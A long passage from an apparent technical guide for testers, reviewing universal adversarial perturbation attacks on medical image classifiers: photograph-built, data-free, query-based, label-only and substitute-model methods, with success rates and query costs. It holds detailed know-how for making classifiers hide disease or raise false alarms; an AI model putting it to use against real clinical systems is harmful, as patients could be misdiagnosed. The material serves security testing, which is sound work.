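The source of the images affected which wrong diagnoses patients would get. Perturbations built from photographs made all three networks classify most chest X-rays as "no pneumonia", so the typical error would be a missed pneumonia. On skin images, Inception V3 most often predicted melanoma, which would cause many false alarms, while VGG16 most often predicted benign keratosis, a harmless growth.

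The dominant class can also differ between attacks on the same network design with the same kind of images. For perturbations built from medical images against Inception V3 at a ζ of 4%, most skin images were classified as actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma in the 2021 paper, while the dominant classes in the 2022 paper were melanoma and benign keratosis. A tester who needs to know whether an attacker could cause one specific misdiagnosis should run a targeted attack instead of relying on whichever class an untargeted attack produces.

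### Targeted attacks, and five weak results

The next table gives the targeted success rates for perturbations built from ImageNet photographs, with the random control in brackets. The last column gives the range across the three networks when Minagi and colleagues used perturbations built from medical images. The budgets are the same as for the untargeted attacks.

| Target class | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | From medical images |
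|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mole | 98.8% (64.1%) | 96.2% (70.2%) | 86.6% (73.3%) | 97.9–99.2% |
| Melanoma | 97.1% (14.5%) | 96.0% (11.8%) | 10.5% (8.8%) | 97.1–97.7% |
| Retina: normal | 98.2% (27.6%) | 99.7% (29.3%) | 92.3% (26.5%) | 98.2–99.4% |
| Retina: new blood vessels (CNV) | 99.2% (26.5%) | 35.5% (26.1%) | 98.3% (25.4%) | 99.3–99.9% |
| Chest X-ray: no pneumonia | 97.6% (55.7%) | 100% (54.4%) | 95.7% (54.8%) | 99.3–99.6% |
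| Chest X-ray: pneumonia | 60.0% (45.0%) | 75.3% (46.1%) | 72.3% (44.1%) | 97.8–99.8% |

In 12 of the 18 combinations, the classifier assigned more than 90% of the patient images to the attacker's chosen class, nearly as many as when the perturbation was built from medical images. For melanoma on Inception V3, the percentage was the same with either kind of image, and an attacker with no medical images could make that classifier label almost every mole as cancer.

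Five combinations did much worse. The melanoma attack on VGG16 did no better than noise, and Open Images photographs gave almost the same result (10.4%). The paper's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but its table lists it under VGG16 and gives ResNet50 a success rate of 96.0%. VGG16 had also been the hardest of the seven networks to push towards melanoma in 2021. The attack on ResNet50 aimed at CNV, an abnormal growth of blood vessels under the retina, reached 35.5% with ImageNet photographs and 48.3% with Open Images. The other three weak results came from the attacks aimed at pneumonia.

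Perturbations built from medical images at the same budgets succeeded almost every time, so none of these failures shows that the classifier is safe. A tester who tried only photographs, on one network and with one target, could easily conclude by mistake that it is.

### Why unbalanced answers weaken an attack

The networks label 80% of the photographs "pneumonia", and Minagi and colleagues attribute the weak attacks on X-rays to this imbalance. A simplified model shows how such an imbalance weakens an attack.

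Suppose the classifier is linear, with a single score that is high for pneumonia. The perturbation v must lower the score to change a "pneumonia" answer and raise it to change a "no pneumonia" answer. If the classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs "pneumonia" and 20 "no pneumonia", adding one step for each photograph would move v a net 60 steps towards "no pneumonia". With a large enough budget, v would change the answer on 80% of the photographs, which the algorithm would count as a success. On X-rays that are half pneumonia and half healthy, the same v would change the answer only on the pneumonia half, a fooling rate of 50%.

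A perturbation towards "pneumonia" would also fool half of the X-rays, but the algorithm does not favour it because it would fool only 20% of the photographs. Real networks are not linear, and the 81.7% fooling rate with medical images shows that one perturbation can change both answers on Inception V3. When the photographs are unbalanced, though, changing both answers adds little to the fooling rate that the algorithm is designed to raise.

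A targeted attack on "pneumonia" has a shortage of useful images because the classifier already puts about 80,000 of the 100,000 photographs in that class, and the algorithm skips them. Only the remaining 20,000 or so can be used to update v, and their number shrinks as v improves.

This explanation fits the X-ray results but not the retinal ones. Minagi and colleagues extend it to the normal retina class, which the models also often predicted for photographs, and describe attacks aimed at that class as less effective. But in their table, those attacks succeeded on 92% to 100% of scans, and the attack that failed was aimed at CNV on ResNet50. The study does not identify the cause of that failure.

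Minagi and colleagues suggest controlling the mix of predicted classes among the photographs, but they did not try it. A tester could run the classifier on the photographs and keep equal numbers from each predicted class, which requires no patient data. For the chest X-ray networks, 100,000 photographs would yield about 20,000 from each class. Until someone measures the effect, this is only a plausible improvement, but checking the mix takes one run of the classifier and shows which targets may come out artificially weak.

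### Why photographs work at all

Minagi and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning changes a large network only a little. If so, a pattern that disrupts the original network's response to photographs should also disrupt the fine-tuned network's response to scans.

Their evidence for the premise comes from *Transfusion* (2019), in which Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They compared each layer's outputs before and after training using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely combinations of one set of neurons can match combinations of another. The lowest layer of ResNet50, a network with 23.6 million parameters, changed far less during training than the lowest layers of much smaller networks.

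Raghu and colleagues' results only partly support the premise, though. The lowest layers of ResNet50 also changed little when its starting weights were random, so a large part of their stability comes from the network being larger than the task requires. Meaningful reuse of ImageNet features was mostly confined to the two lowest layers or groups of layers, and the higher ones probably had to change much more. A perturbation could still exploit the reused features, such as edges and textures, because every later layer depends on them.

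*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes that each output score of the fine-tuned network may be a weighted sum of the original network's output scores, so an attack that scrambles the original scores would scramble the new ones too.

More direct evidence comes from attacks computed without the fine-tuned weights. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. They used only the pretrained network to compute a separate perturbation for each image, changing no pixel value by more than 10 levels. They then applied these perturbations to fine-tuned versions of the network on ten non-medical datasets, and on average more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

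Zheng and colleagues also compared fine-tuning methods. Classifiers were more vulnerable when the pretrained weights were frozen and only small added modules were trained than when all the weights were adjusted. This would be expected if the attack depends on how much of the original network remains unchanged.

To test the explanation on medical images, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception V3 on each medical dataset from random weights instead of pretrained ones. They trained for 300 passes instead of 50, then attacked the new networks at twice the earlier budgets.

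| Task | Budget | From medical images | From ImageNet photographs | Random control | Test accuracy (with pretraining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ζ = 8%, L2 | 92.7% | 50.0% | 7.3% | 79.2% (87.7%) |
| Retinal OCT | ζ = 16%, L∞ | 74.5% | 75.3% | 9.9% | 95.3% (95.5%) |
| Chest X-ray | ζ = 8%, L2 | 45.9% | 22.2% | 0.4% | 97.8% (97.6%) |

The skin result supports the explanation best, because removing pretraining weakened only the perturbation built from photographs. It fooled the network on 50% of images instead of 80%, despite the doubled budget. The perturbation built from medical images still fooled the network on more than 90%.

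The chest X-ray results give weaker support. The photograph attack fell from about 50% to 22.2%, but the attack built from medical images also fell, from 81.7% to 45.9%. The new network was harder to fool with either attack, so only part of the photograph attack's drop can come from removing ImageNet.

Pretraining alone cannot explain why photographs work, because the retinal network was never trained on photographs, yet perturbations built from them worked as well against it as those built from retinal scans. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 40 grey levels, which is a lot for scans that are mostly dark, but random noise of the same size changed only 9.9% of the answers. Minagi and colleagues mention in another context that convolutional networks, the family to which all their models belong, are sensitive to simple wave patterns. This weakness might not depend on the training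 images and could explain the retinal result, but they did not test this.

Pretraining therefore makes an attack built from photographs easier, but the attack can work without it. Training from random weights is a poor remedy when data are scarce. It lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 8.5 points and still left half of the skin images vulnerable.

### Transformers and medical pretraining

The photograph experiments covered three convolutional networks, all older than the vision transformers that many developers now fine-tune. Developers can also pretrain on large collections of unlabelled medical images instead of ImageNet. Minagi and colleagues suggested this might avoid the weakness, but they lacked the data to test it.

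Some later attacks on pretrained networks assume even less knowledge than theirs. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), the attacker has a public pretrained network but does not know its training data or the task it will later be adapted for. The attacker builds one universal perturbation for every classifier that uses the network. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier returns the label the attacker chose. A hospital that fine-tunes a public network and keeps the result secret would face such attackers.

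*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on medically pretrained transformers. The study covered seven networks pretrained on images of stained tissue. Developers typically leave such a network unchanged and train a small classifier on its output, a list of numbers called features.

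Wang and colleagues did not try to change the class label. They adjusted a single perturbation, using a form of PGD, until the features of the perturbed images pointed in directions as different as possible from those of the originals. Their measure was the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and falls as they diverge:

cos(f, f′) = (f · f′) / (‖f‖₂ ‖f′‖₂)

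Here f is the feature list of the original image and f′ is the feature list of the perturbed image. This method doesn't need diagnosis labels or the final classifier.

The perturbation changed no colour value by more than 20 levels, but it reduced accuracy in classifying nine tissue types from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from random guessing. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect. The perturbation also lowered the accuracy of networks it was not built to attack. Medical pretraining does not protect a classifier from universal perturbations.

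Wang and colleagues built their perturbation from tissue images, so their experiment does not repeat the photograph attack. But those images did not have to match the target closely. A perturbation built on colorectal tissue also cut accuracy on images of six other tumour types, by 16 to 52 points depending on the network. A tester who cannot get a hospital's own slides may therefore be able to use a public collection of another tissue, which could produce a stronger perturbation than photographs.

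They also needed few images, since using 100,000 instead of 900 brought no significant improvement. Building a perturbation from 900 took about 13 minutes. Rerunning the method with 900 photographs instead of the tissue images would show directly whether medical pretraining removes the weakness that Minagi and colleagues found.

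## Building a perturbation with no images at all

The standard algorithm for universal perturbations needs images for the model to misclassify. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran it on GoogLeNet without images, and it did not converge. When they gave it random noise in the brightness range of real images, the perturbation changed 10.6% of the network's predictions on ImageNet photographs, about as many as a random control. A data-free method therefore needs either a different objective or a way to make stand-in images from the model's weights.

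### Overloading the layers

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each made of many filters. A filter's output, called its activation, is high wherever the input contains a particular pattern, such as an edge in the first layer or part of an object in a later one. The last layers use these activations to choose a class.

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, looked for a perturbation that makes the filters respond strongly in every layer. They fed the perturbation δ to the network by itself, as if it were an image, and minimised the loss

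L(δ) = −log( a₁(δ) × a₂(δ) × … × a_K(δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ξ

where aᵢ(δ) is the average activation in convolutional layer i and K is the number of such layers. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss raises the activations. The search starts from random noise, follows the gradient of the loss, and after each step clips every pixel value to within 10 grey levels of zero. The weights stay fixed throughout.

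Multiplying the activations forces the perturbation to affect every layer. If two layers have average activations of 10 and 10, the product is 100, but with 19 and 1 it is only 19, although both pairs add up to 20. Mopuri and Garg found that the product gave stronger perturbations than other combinations, such as the sum.

When an attacker adds δ to a scan, the filters respond partly to the anatomy and partly to δ. The false responses from one layer become part of the input to the next, so the error builds up. In VGG16, the relative change in the activations grew steadily with depth. By the last layers, the pattern of responses may no longer match the original class.

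The loss measures the network's response to δ alone, but the attack depends on its response to the scan and δ together. Convolution is linear, so in the first layer, before the nonlinear step, the responses to the scan and to δ add. This is no longer true deeper in the network, and measurements on VGG16 by Mopuri and colleagues suggested that the network as a whole did not behave linearly. Only experiments can show whether the perturbation still works on real images.

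Their method, GD-UAP, improves on Fast Feature Fool in three ways. It replaces the average activation with the L2 norm, which raised fooling rates by about 3 percentage points in a direct comparison. It halves the perturbation whenever most pixels have reached the limit, because clipping would otherwise cancel further updates. It can also add δ to random noise d that has the average brightness and range of real images:

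L(δ) = −Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(d + δ)‖₂

Aᵢ is the full set of activations in layer i. The noise makes the search more realistic, because the values in δ alone range only from −10 to 10, while those in an image range from 0 to 255. Across six ImageNet networks, the noise raised the average fooling rate from 57.6% to 69.2%.

GD-UAP is almost data-free. It uses 1,000 unrelated photographs to determine when to stop, but not to compute the gradient, and a tester can take these photographs from any public collection.

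Perturbations built without images depend less on the training data than those built from images. Mopuri and Garg built perturbations on networks trained on ImageNet, then applied them to networks of the same design trained on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs. The fooling rate differed between the two by 4 points for VGG16 and 6 for GoogLeNet, compared with 19 and 25 points for perturbations built from ImageNet photographs. This is encouraging for tests of hospital classifiers, which often use a public design with different training data. But both datasets consist of photographs, so the result does not show how well a perturbation would carry over to networks trained on scans.

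### Images drawn out of the classifier

A tester can also generate images from the classifier and use them like real ones. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, call these images class impressions and make each one as follows:

1. Choose a class c and start from an image of random noise.
2. Change the image to raise the network's score for c, the number it computes before converting scores into probabilities.
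3. Apply small random rotations, crops, colour changes and noise along the way, so that the result does not depend on exact pixel positions.
4. Stop when the predicted probability of c reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and hard examples.

They made ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then trained a second network, a generator, to turn ten random numbers into a perturbation v. The generator's main loss is

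L = −log(1 − p_c(x + v))

where x is a class impression, c is the class the classifier gives it, and p_c is the probability of that class after the perturbation. A further term rewards the generator for producing varied perturbations.

The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet photographs for perturbations made with full access to each network's weights and an L∞ limit of 10 levels. The GD-UAP figures are for the version that uses the noise stand-in.

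| Network | Random control | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP | Class impressions | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 81.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| VGG16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 63.1% | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| VGG19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 64.7% | 69.5% or 72.8% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 60.7% | 84.0% |

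*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* gives two figures for VGG19. Class impressions come within 10 or 12 points of real images on every network except ResNet-152, by far the deepest, where they fall 23 points short and GD-UAP falls 47 points short. A weak result from an older data-free method on a deep network may therefore be due more to the method than to the network.

Class impressions of the same class tend to look alike. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, sought more variety by aiming for a whole set of class probabilities, such as 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% spread over the rest. Their method has three steps:

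1. Measure how similar the network treats each pair of classes as being. Each class has a list of weights in the last layer, and the cosine similarity of two lists serves as the measure.
2. Draw target probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of numbers that add up to 1. The similarities set its parameters, so similar classes tend to share probability.
3. Start from noise and change the image until the network's output matches the target.

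With the same kind of generator, these "data impressions" gave higher fooling rates than class impressions on all three collections tested. The rate rose from 90.2% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), from 91.3% to 96.4% on greyscale pictures of clothing, and from 91.1% to 96.5% on handwritten digits. All three collections have ten classes, and the networks took images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

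The formula fails for two-class classifiers such as the chest X-ray networks. Nayak and colleagues rescale each class's similarities so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0. With only two classes, this gives 1 for the class itself and 0 for the other, whatever the weights are. The targets then put all the probability on one class, and the data impressions become class impressions. A tester could restore the variety by choosing targets directly, such as 90/10, 70/30 and 55/45.

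Most data impressions looked nothing like the training images, although some showed a recognisable bird or car. An image synthesised from a hospital's classifier could still contain information about patients even if it looks nothing like a scan, so the hospital should treat such images as carefully as the classifier's weights.

### Using the perturbation as its own training material

Random noise contains no objects, so it is a poor substitute for photographs. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, found a better one in the unfinished perturbation. A network classified one of their perturbations as "safe" (the kind with a lock), but it classified cropped parts of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". The perturbation therefore already contained patterns that the network associates with different objects. Their method, PSP-UAP,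 repeats these steps up to 10,000 times:

1. Add random noise to the current perturbation.
2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size. These are the training images for this round.
3. Rotate or rescale the images, or shuffle blocks within them.
4. Compare the network's output on each image with and without the perturbation, and give more weight to images whose output hardly changes.
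5. Update the perturbation to raise the activations, as in GD-UAP, and clip it to the budget.

Step 4 compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight is the reciprocal of this divergence. The printed loss places the weight inside a logarithm, where a constant weight would drop out of the gradient, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.

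Lee and colleagues compared PSP-UAP with earlier data-free methods on ImageNet, again with a budget of 10 levels and access to the weights. Three of these methods came out between 2021 and 2023. Cosine-UAP makes the network's outputs with and without the perturbation as dissimilar as possible, AT-UAP-U attacks images of random noise, and TRM-UAP raises positive activations relative to negative ones.

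| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 85.2% | 90.0% | 87.3% | 46.0% | 45.9% | 70.9% |
| Class impressions | 89.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| Cosine-UAP | 91.1% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| TRM-UAP | 93.5% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| AT-UAP-U | 96.7% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
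| PSP-UAP | 91.8% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 81.4% | 90.0% |

PSP-UAP has the highest average, but only by 2 points, and the lead comes mainly from ResNet-152. Three older methods did better on GoogLeNet. Small differences in this table mean little, because results for the same method vary between papers. Lee and colleagues report 90.0% for GD-UAP on VGG16, while the method's inventors reported 63.1%. On GoogLeNet, Lee and colleagues' figure is lower than the inventors', at 45.9% against 71.4%.

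PSP-UAP reached 77.6% on ResNet50 and 65.4% on Inception V3, two designs that also appear in the medical experiments. SGA-UAP, a leading method that uses the ImageNet training images, did better against networks whose weights the attacker held, averaging 95.9% on the five networks in the table.

### Patterns from computer graphics

Some perturbations can be built without images or model weights. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) noticed that universal perturbations often resemble the artificial textures that film studios and game developers use for natural-looking surfaces, and they tested two such textures.

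Perlin noise assigns a random direction to each point of a grid and blends smoothly between the points. The researchers added up several copies at different scales and passed the total S through a sine function:

G(x, y) = sin( 2πφ · S(x, y) )

The sine turns gentle slopes into sharp bands, and φ sets how closely the bands are spaced. Four numbers control the pattern. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch at random positions, and four numbers set the stripes' width, spacing and direction.

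Randomly chosen patterns fooled the networks on more than half of 5,000 ImageNet photographs on average, far more than uniform random noise did. The best single patterns fooled a network on up to 90% of the photographs. These results suggest that the networks are sensitive to repeated edges, whatever the objects in the image.

A tester could use the same patterns to check whether this sensitivity explains why photographs worked even against the retinal classifier trained from random weights.

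### From photographs to scans

None of the papers on these methods reports a test on a medical classifier. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) covers skin, retinal and chest X-ray classifiers and doesn't need their weights, but it builds its perturbations from input images. The evidence for image-free methods therefore comes from classifiers of photographs, clothing and digits, which differ from medical classifiers in several ways.

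An ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, so it can assign an image with disrupted features to any of 999 wrong ones. A chest X-ray classifier may have only two classes, which leaves one wrong answer for each scan. Activation-based methods don't choose a target class, so they may push scans towards the class most of them are already assigned. As in the triage example, the fooling rate would then be low even if the classifier stopped reporting any abnormal findings.

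Some software copies a greyscale scan into three colour channels to suit a network designed for photographs. An attacker who alters the scan before that step can only make the same change in all three channels, so a tester has to impose this limit while building the perturbation. Otherwise the search could find a colour pattern that the attacker couldn't add to a greyscale scan.

A black pixel can't get any darker, so subtracting 10 levels from it has no effect. On dark retinal scans, a perturbation therefore loses much of its negative part. GD-UAP uses random noise in place of real images, and that noise should be as dark as the scans. The hospital only needs to send the scans' average brightness and how much the brightness varies to make this match possible.

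Chest X-rays use standardised views that show the same organs in roughly the same places, so a perturbation that works on one is more likely to work on the next. But only an attacker with real X-rays can exploit this layout, so the gap between image-free attacks and attacks that use medical images could be larger than on ImageNet.

### Choosing between photographs, synthesised images and no images

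A data-free method can be useful even though photographs are free to download, because photographs can differ too much from the images the target model was trained on. When Mopuri and colleagues ran the standard algorithm with 10,000 Places-205 photographs against GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, it reached a fooling rate of only 28.2%, while GD-UAP reached 71.4% with no training images. Photographs differ from X-rays even more than the scenes in Places-205 differ from the objects in ImageNet. Still, perturbations built from photographs have fooled medical classifiers, and no data-free method has yet been shown to do so.

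| Tester's situation | Use | Computing cost | Expected strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | Photographs first | One pass through about 100,000 images | Moderate to high on medical classifiers |
| Has the weights; photographs fall mostly into one class, or a target class resists | Class impressions, in equal numbers per class | Highest, since each image needs its own search | Close to real images on most ImageNet networks; unknown on scans |
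| Has the weights; wants a second, independent attack | PSP-UAP | Up to 10,000 rounds of 10 samples | 65–96% on the ImageNet networks above; unknown on scans |
| Has no weights | Perlin and Gabor patterns | Almost none to build | Up to 90% on ImageNet; unknown on scans |

Photographs and PSP-UAP require about the same amount of computation, because 10,000 rounds of ten samples also make 100,000 gradient computations. Class impressions can require far more. At 200 steps each, 10,000 impressions require two million gradient computations. A two-class model may need fewer impressions, and generating 1,000 would require 200,000 computations.

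The photograph attacks on chest X-rays were probably weaker because the classifier's predictions for the photographs were split unevenly between classes. Class impressions could correct this imbalance, since a tester can synthesise equal numbers of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" images and run the targeted algorithm on them. Nobody has reported trying this on a medical classifier, but it requires only the model's weights.

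To test whether an attack can cause a specific misdiagnosis, such as making urgent X-rays look "not urgent", the tester should use photographs or class impressions, because PSP-UAP and GD-UAP cannot target a chosen class. For an untargeted test, it makes sense to build some perturbations from photographs and others with PSP-UAP, then measure each on the hospital's scans. The stronger result is the better estimate of what an attacker could do.

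A tester without the weights can generate a few dozen Perlin and Gabor patterns in minutes and send them to the hospital as files. The hospital then adds each pattern to its stored scans and runs the classifier on them once. If none of the patterns fools the classifier, that is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can query it or build a substitute model.

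## Testing without the model's weights: queries and substitute models

A tester without the weights can usually find more effective perturbations than Perlin and Gabor patterns, which are not tailored to the classifier. The tester can send the classifier many images and adjust the perturbation based on the outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and check whether it also fools the classifier.

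### Searching with queries

A query is one image submitted to the classifier. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto built universal perturbations from queries alone. Their method needs a set of images to search on and a classifier that returns a confidence score, or predicted probability, for every class. It is a form of hill climbing, which makes small random changes and keeps those that help:

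1. Set the perturbation δ to zero and record the class C(x) that the classifier gives each image x.
2. Pick a pattern at random, subtract a small amount of it from δ, and project the result back into the budget. Call the result δ′.
3. Run the classifier on every image with δ′ added, and total its confidence in the original classes.
4. If the total has fallen, keep δ′. If not, add the pattern instead of subtracting it and test again. If that fails too, discard the pattern.
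5. Stop when every image has changed class or after 5,000 steps.

The test for keeping a change is

Σ p(C(x) | x + δ′) < Σ p(C(x) | x + δ)

where p is the confidence score and the sums run over all the images. Suppose the scores for three images are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and a new pattern changes them to 0.85, 0.82 and 0.55. The total falls from 2.30 to 2.22, so the search keeps the pattern, although one score rose and no label changed. For a targeted attack, the search keeps a pattern if the total confidence in the target class rises.

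The patterns are smooth cosine waves. In an image with d pixels on each side, the pattern with frequencies u and v has the value

cos( πu(2i + 1) / 2d ) × cos( πv(2j + 1) / 2d )

at row i and column j, up to a constant factor. Koga and Takemoto used only the lowest 28 of 299 frequencies. If that limit applies in each direction, a greyscale image has 28 × 28 = 784 patterns, and the finest has stripes about 11 pixels wide. Changing one pixel at a time would also be possible, but in a large image each change would barely move the scores. Broad stripes should also survive resizing better than fine noise.

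They searched on 1,000 skin images, 800 retinal scans or 200 chest X-rays from the test sets, then measured the effect on the remaining test images. Their attacker therefore doesn't need the training data, but still needs medical images of the right kind. The experiments don't show whether photographs, or scans from another hospital, would work instead.

| Network | Skin, L2 | Skin, L∞ | Retina, L2 | Retina, L∞ | Chest, L2 | Chest, L∞ |
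|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 31.7% | 44.9% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| ResNet50 | 71.9% | 33.9% | 5.5% | 69.3% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| VGG16 | 76.6% | 38.9% | 40.9% | 75.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

These are fooling rates at a ζ of 8% for the retinal scans and 4% for the other images. The random controls ranged from 0.7% to 13.6%. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 40% to 90%, but four of the 18 results in the table are below 40%. The retinal results for ResNet50 show how much the perturbation limit matters. An L2 limit of 8% allows a typical change of about 4 grey levels per pixel, while the L∞ limit allows every pixel to change by 20.

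For skin images on Inception V3, the search came fairly close to the 92.2% that Hirano and colleagues achieved with the weights and seven times as many images. On chest X-rays, it reached only about half of their 81.7% because it made the model classify nearly all the X-rays as "pneumonia". The search can also work with fewer images. With 100 skin images, it fooled Inception V3 and VGG16 on more than half of new images and ResNet50 on about 30%. With 500, it fooled all three on more than 60%.

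### Targeted searches that failed

Targeted searches gave very uneven results. The next table shows targeted success rates, with the random control in brackets.

| Target class | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 60.9% (10.4%) | 81.2% (10.6%) | 79.0% (7.7%) |
| Common mole | 63.8% (64.8%) | 76.0% (66.6%) | 80.0% (72.4%) |
| Retina: CNV | 92.2% (25.2%) | 93.5% (24.8%) | 97.9% (24.6%) |
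| Retina: normal | 27.3% (27.2%) | 28.6% (28.3%) | 25.1% (26.5%) |
| Chest X-ray: pneumonia | 91.8% (45.9%) | 97.6% (42.4%) | 97.1% (48.5%) |
| Chest X-ray: no pneumonia | 67.1% (54.4%) | 53.8% (57.6%) | 97.4% (51.5%) |

The search could get healthy patients classified as ill, but it mostly failed to do the reverse. Koga and Takemoto suggest that unbalanced data partly explain this. Most skin images show moles, so the model's confidence in "mole" starts high and few patterns can raise it further. Imbalance can't explain the failures on retinal scans and chest X-rays, whose datasets had equal numbers of images in each class. Their other suggestion, that confidence scores carry less information than gradients, fits these cases better.

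The classifiers were vulnerable to such attacks, since the photograph attack by Minagi and colleagues, which used the weights, succeeded within the same budgets with both the normal retina and "no pneumonia" as targets. A failed query search is therefore poor evidence of safety if the threat model involves hiding disease, as in the triage example.

### What two million queries look like

Every trial runs the classifier on the whole set of images, and each step can take two trials. For the chest X-rays, the maximum is

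200 images × 5,000 steps × 2 trials = 2,000,000 queries

The same calculation gives 8 million queries for the retinal scans and 10 million for the skin images. A search that uses all 5,000 steps needs at least half that many, because each step takes at least one trial.

A vendor's tester with a private copy of the classifier can run two million queries in less than three hours, assuming 200 images a second. An intruder who has to use the hospital's normal workflow would take far longer, since a department that takes 300 chest X-rays a day would need 18 years to produce two million. The intruder would have to submit the same 200 X-rays up to 10,000 times each, which anyone who looked at the logs would notice. Even at one query a second through an outside interface, the search could last 23 days.

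Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries poses few problems, since the attacker runs the search only once and can then use the perturbation on any image. This is right about computing time but leaves out the risk of discovery, and a limit on queries could block the search altogether. The tester should therefore run the search on a separate test installation. The report should give the number of queries along with the fooling rate, because an attacker would need something close to private access to make two million queries.

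### When the classifier returns only a label

A triage service may return "urgent" or "not urgent" with no score, which rules out the search above. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) showed that labels alone can be enough for an attack. At each step, the method takes a diagonal line of pixels in one colour channel and shifts it sideways by a random amount. It tries adding the line to the perturbation and subtracting it, and keeps the version that changes more labels. It also carries over most of the previous changes so successive steps don't cancel out. The result is a striped pattern, chosen because the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to stripes.

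A perturbation computed from 500 photographs, without the weights, fooled VGG16 on 77.4% of new ImageNet photographs. The standard algorithm reached 57.8% with the same number of photographs, even though it used the weights. Both percentages count only photographs that the network had classified correctly. The perturbation changed a typical colour value by about 10 grey levels, assuming the usual VGG16 input of 224 × 224 pixels. With 500 photographs, 1,000 steps and two trials per step, the search took up to a million queries.

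Wu and colleagues did not test medical images, and a two-class medical classifier could be harder to attack this way. A label changes only when an image crosses the boundary between classes. If the classifier is confident about nearly every X-ray, hundreds of early steps may change no labels, so the search has no basis for choosing one pattern over another. An ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, so some photographs are always close to a boundary.

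### Attacks from a substitute model

An attacker who builds perturbations on a substitute model needs no queries. Bortsova and colleagues measured how well such perturbations transfer in three specialties, using classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The classifiers used two architectures, Inception V3 and DenseNet-121. A separate perturbation was computed for each image with FGSM and PGD and limited to ε = 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, so no pixel changed by more than 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 grey levels.

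They reported results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the attack has made healthy images tend to score higher than diseased ones.

In the experiment closest to a hospital's situation, the target model was trained on a small private set of about 3,900 eye photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 tissue images. The substitute was trained on roughly ten times as many images, none of them from the target's set.

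| Starting weights of both models | Architectures | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Same | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Different | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Same | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Different | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

After the attack, the pretrained eye classifiers scored a diseased eye above a healthy one in only 13% of pairs. They did worse than guessing even when the substitute model had a different architecture from the classifier's.

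The eye classifier trained from random starting weights had an AUC of only 0.61 before any attack. That left little room for the AUC to fall, which may explain why random starting weights seem to give almost complete protection. The lymph node results allow a fairer comparison because the pretrained classifier and the one trained from random weights performed about equally well without an attack. In those results, the same-architecture attack reduced AUC by 0.06 for the pretrained classifier and by 0.03 for the one trained from random weights.

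### What makes a good substitute

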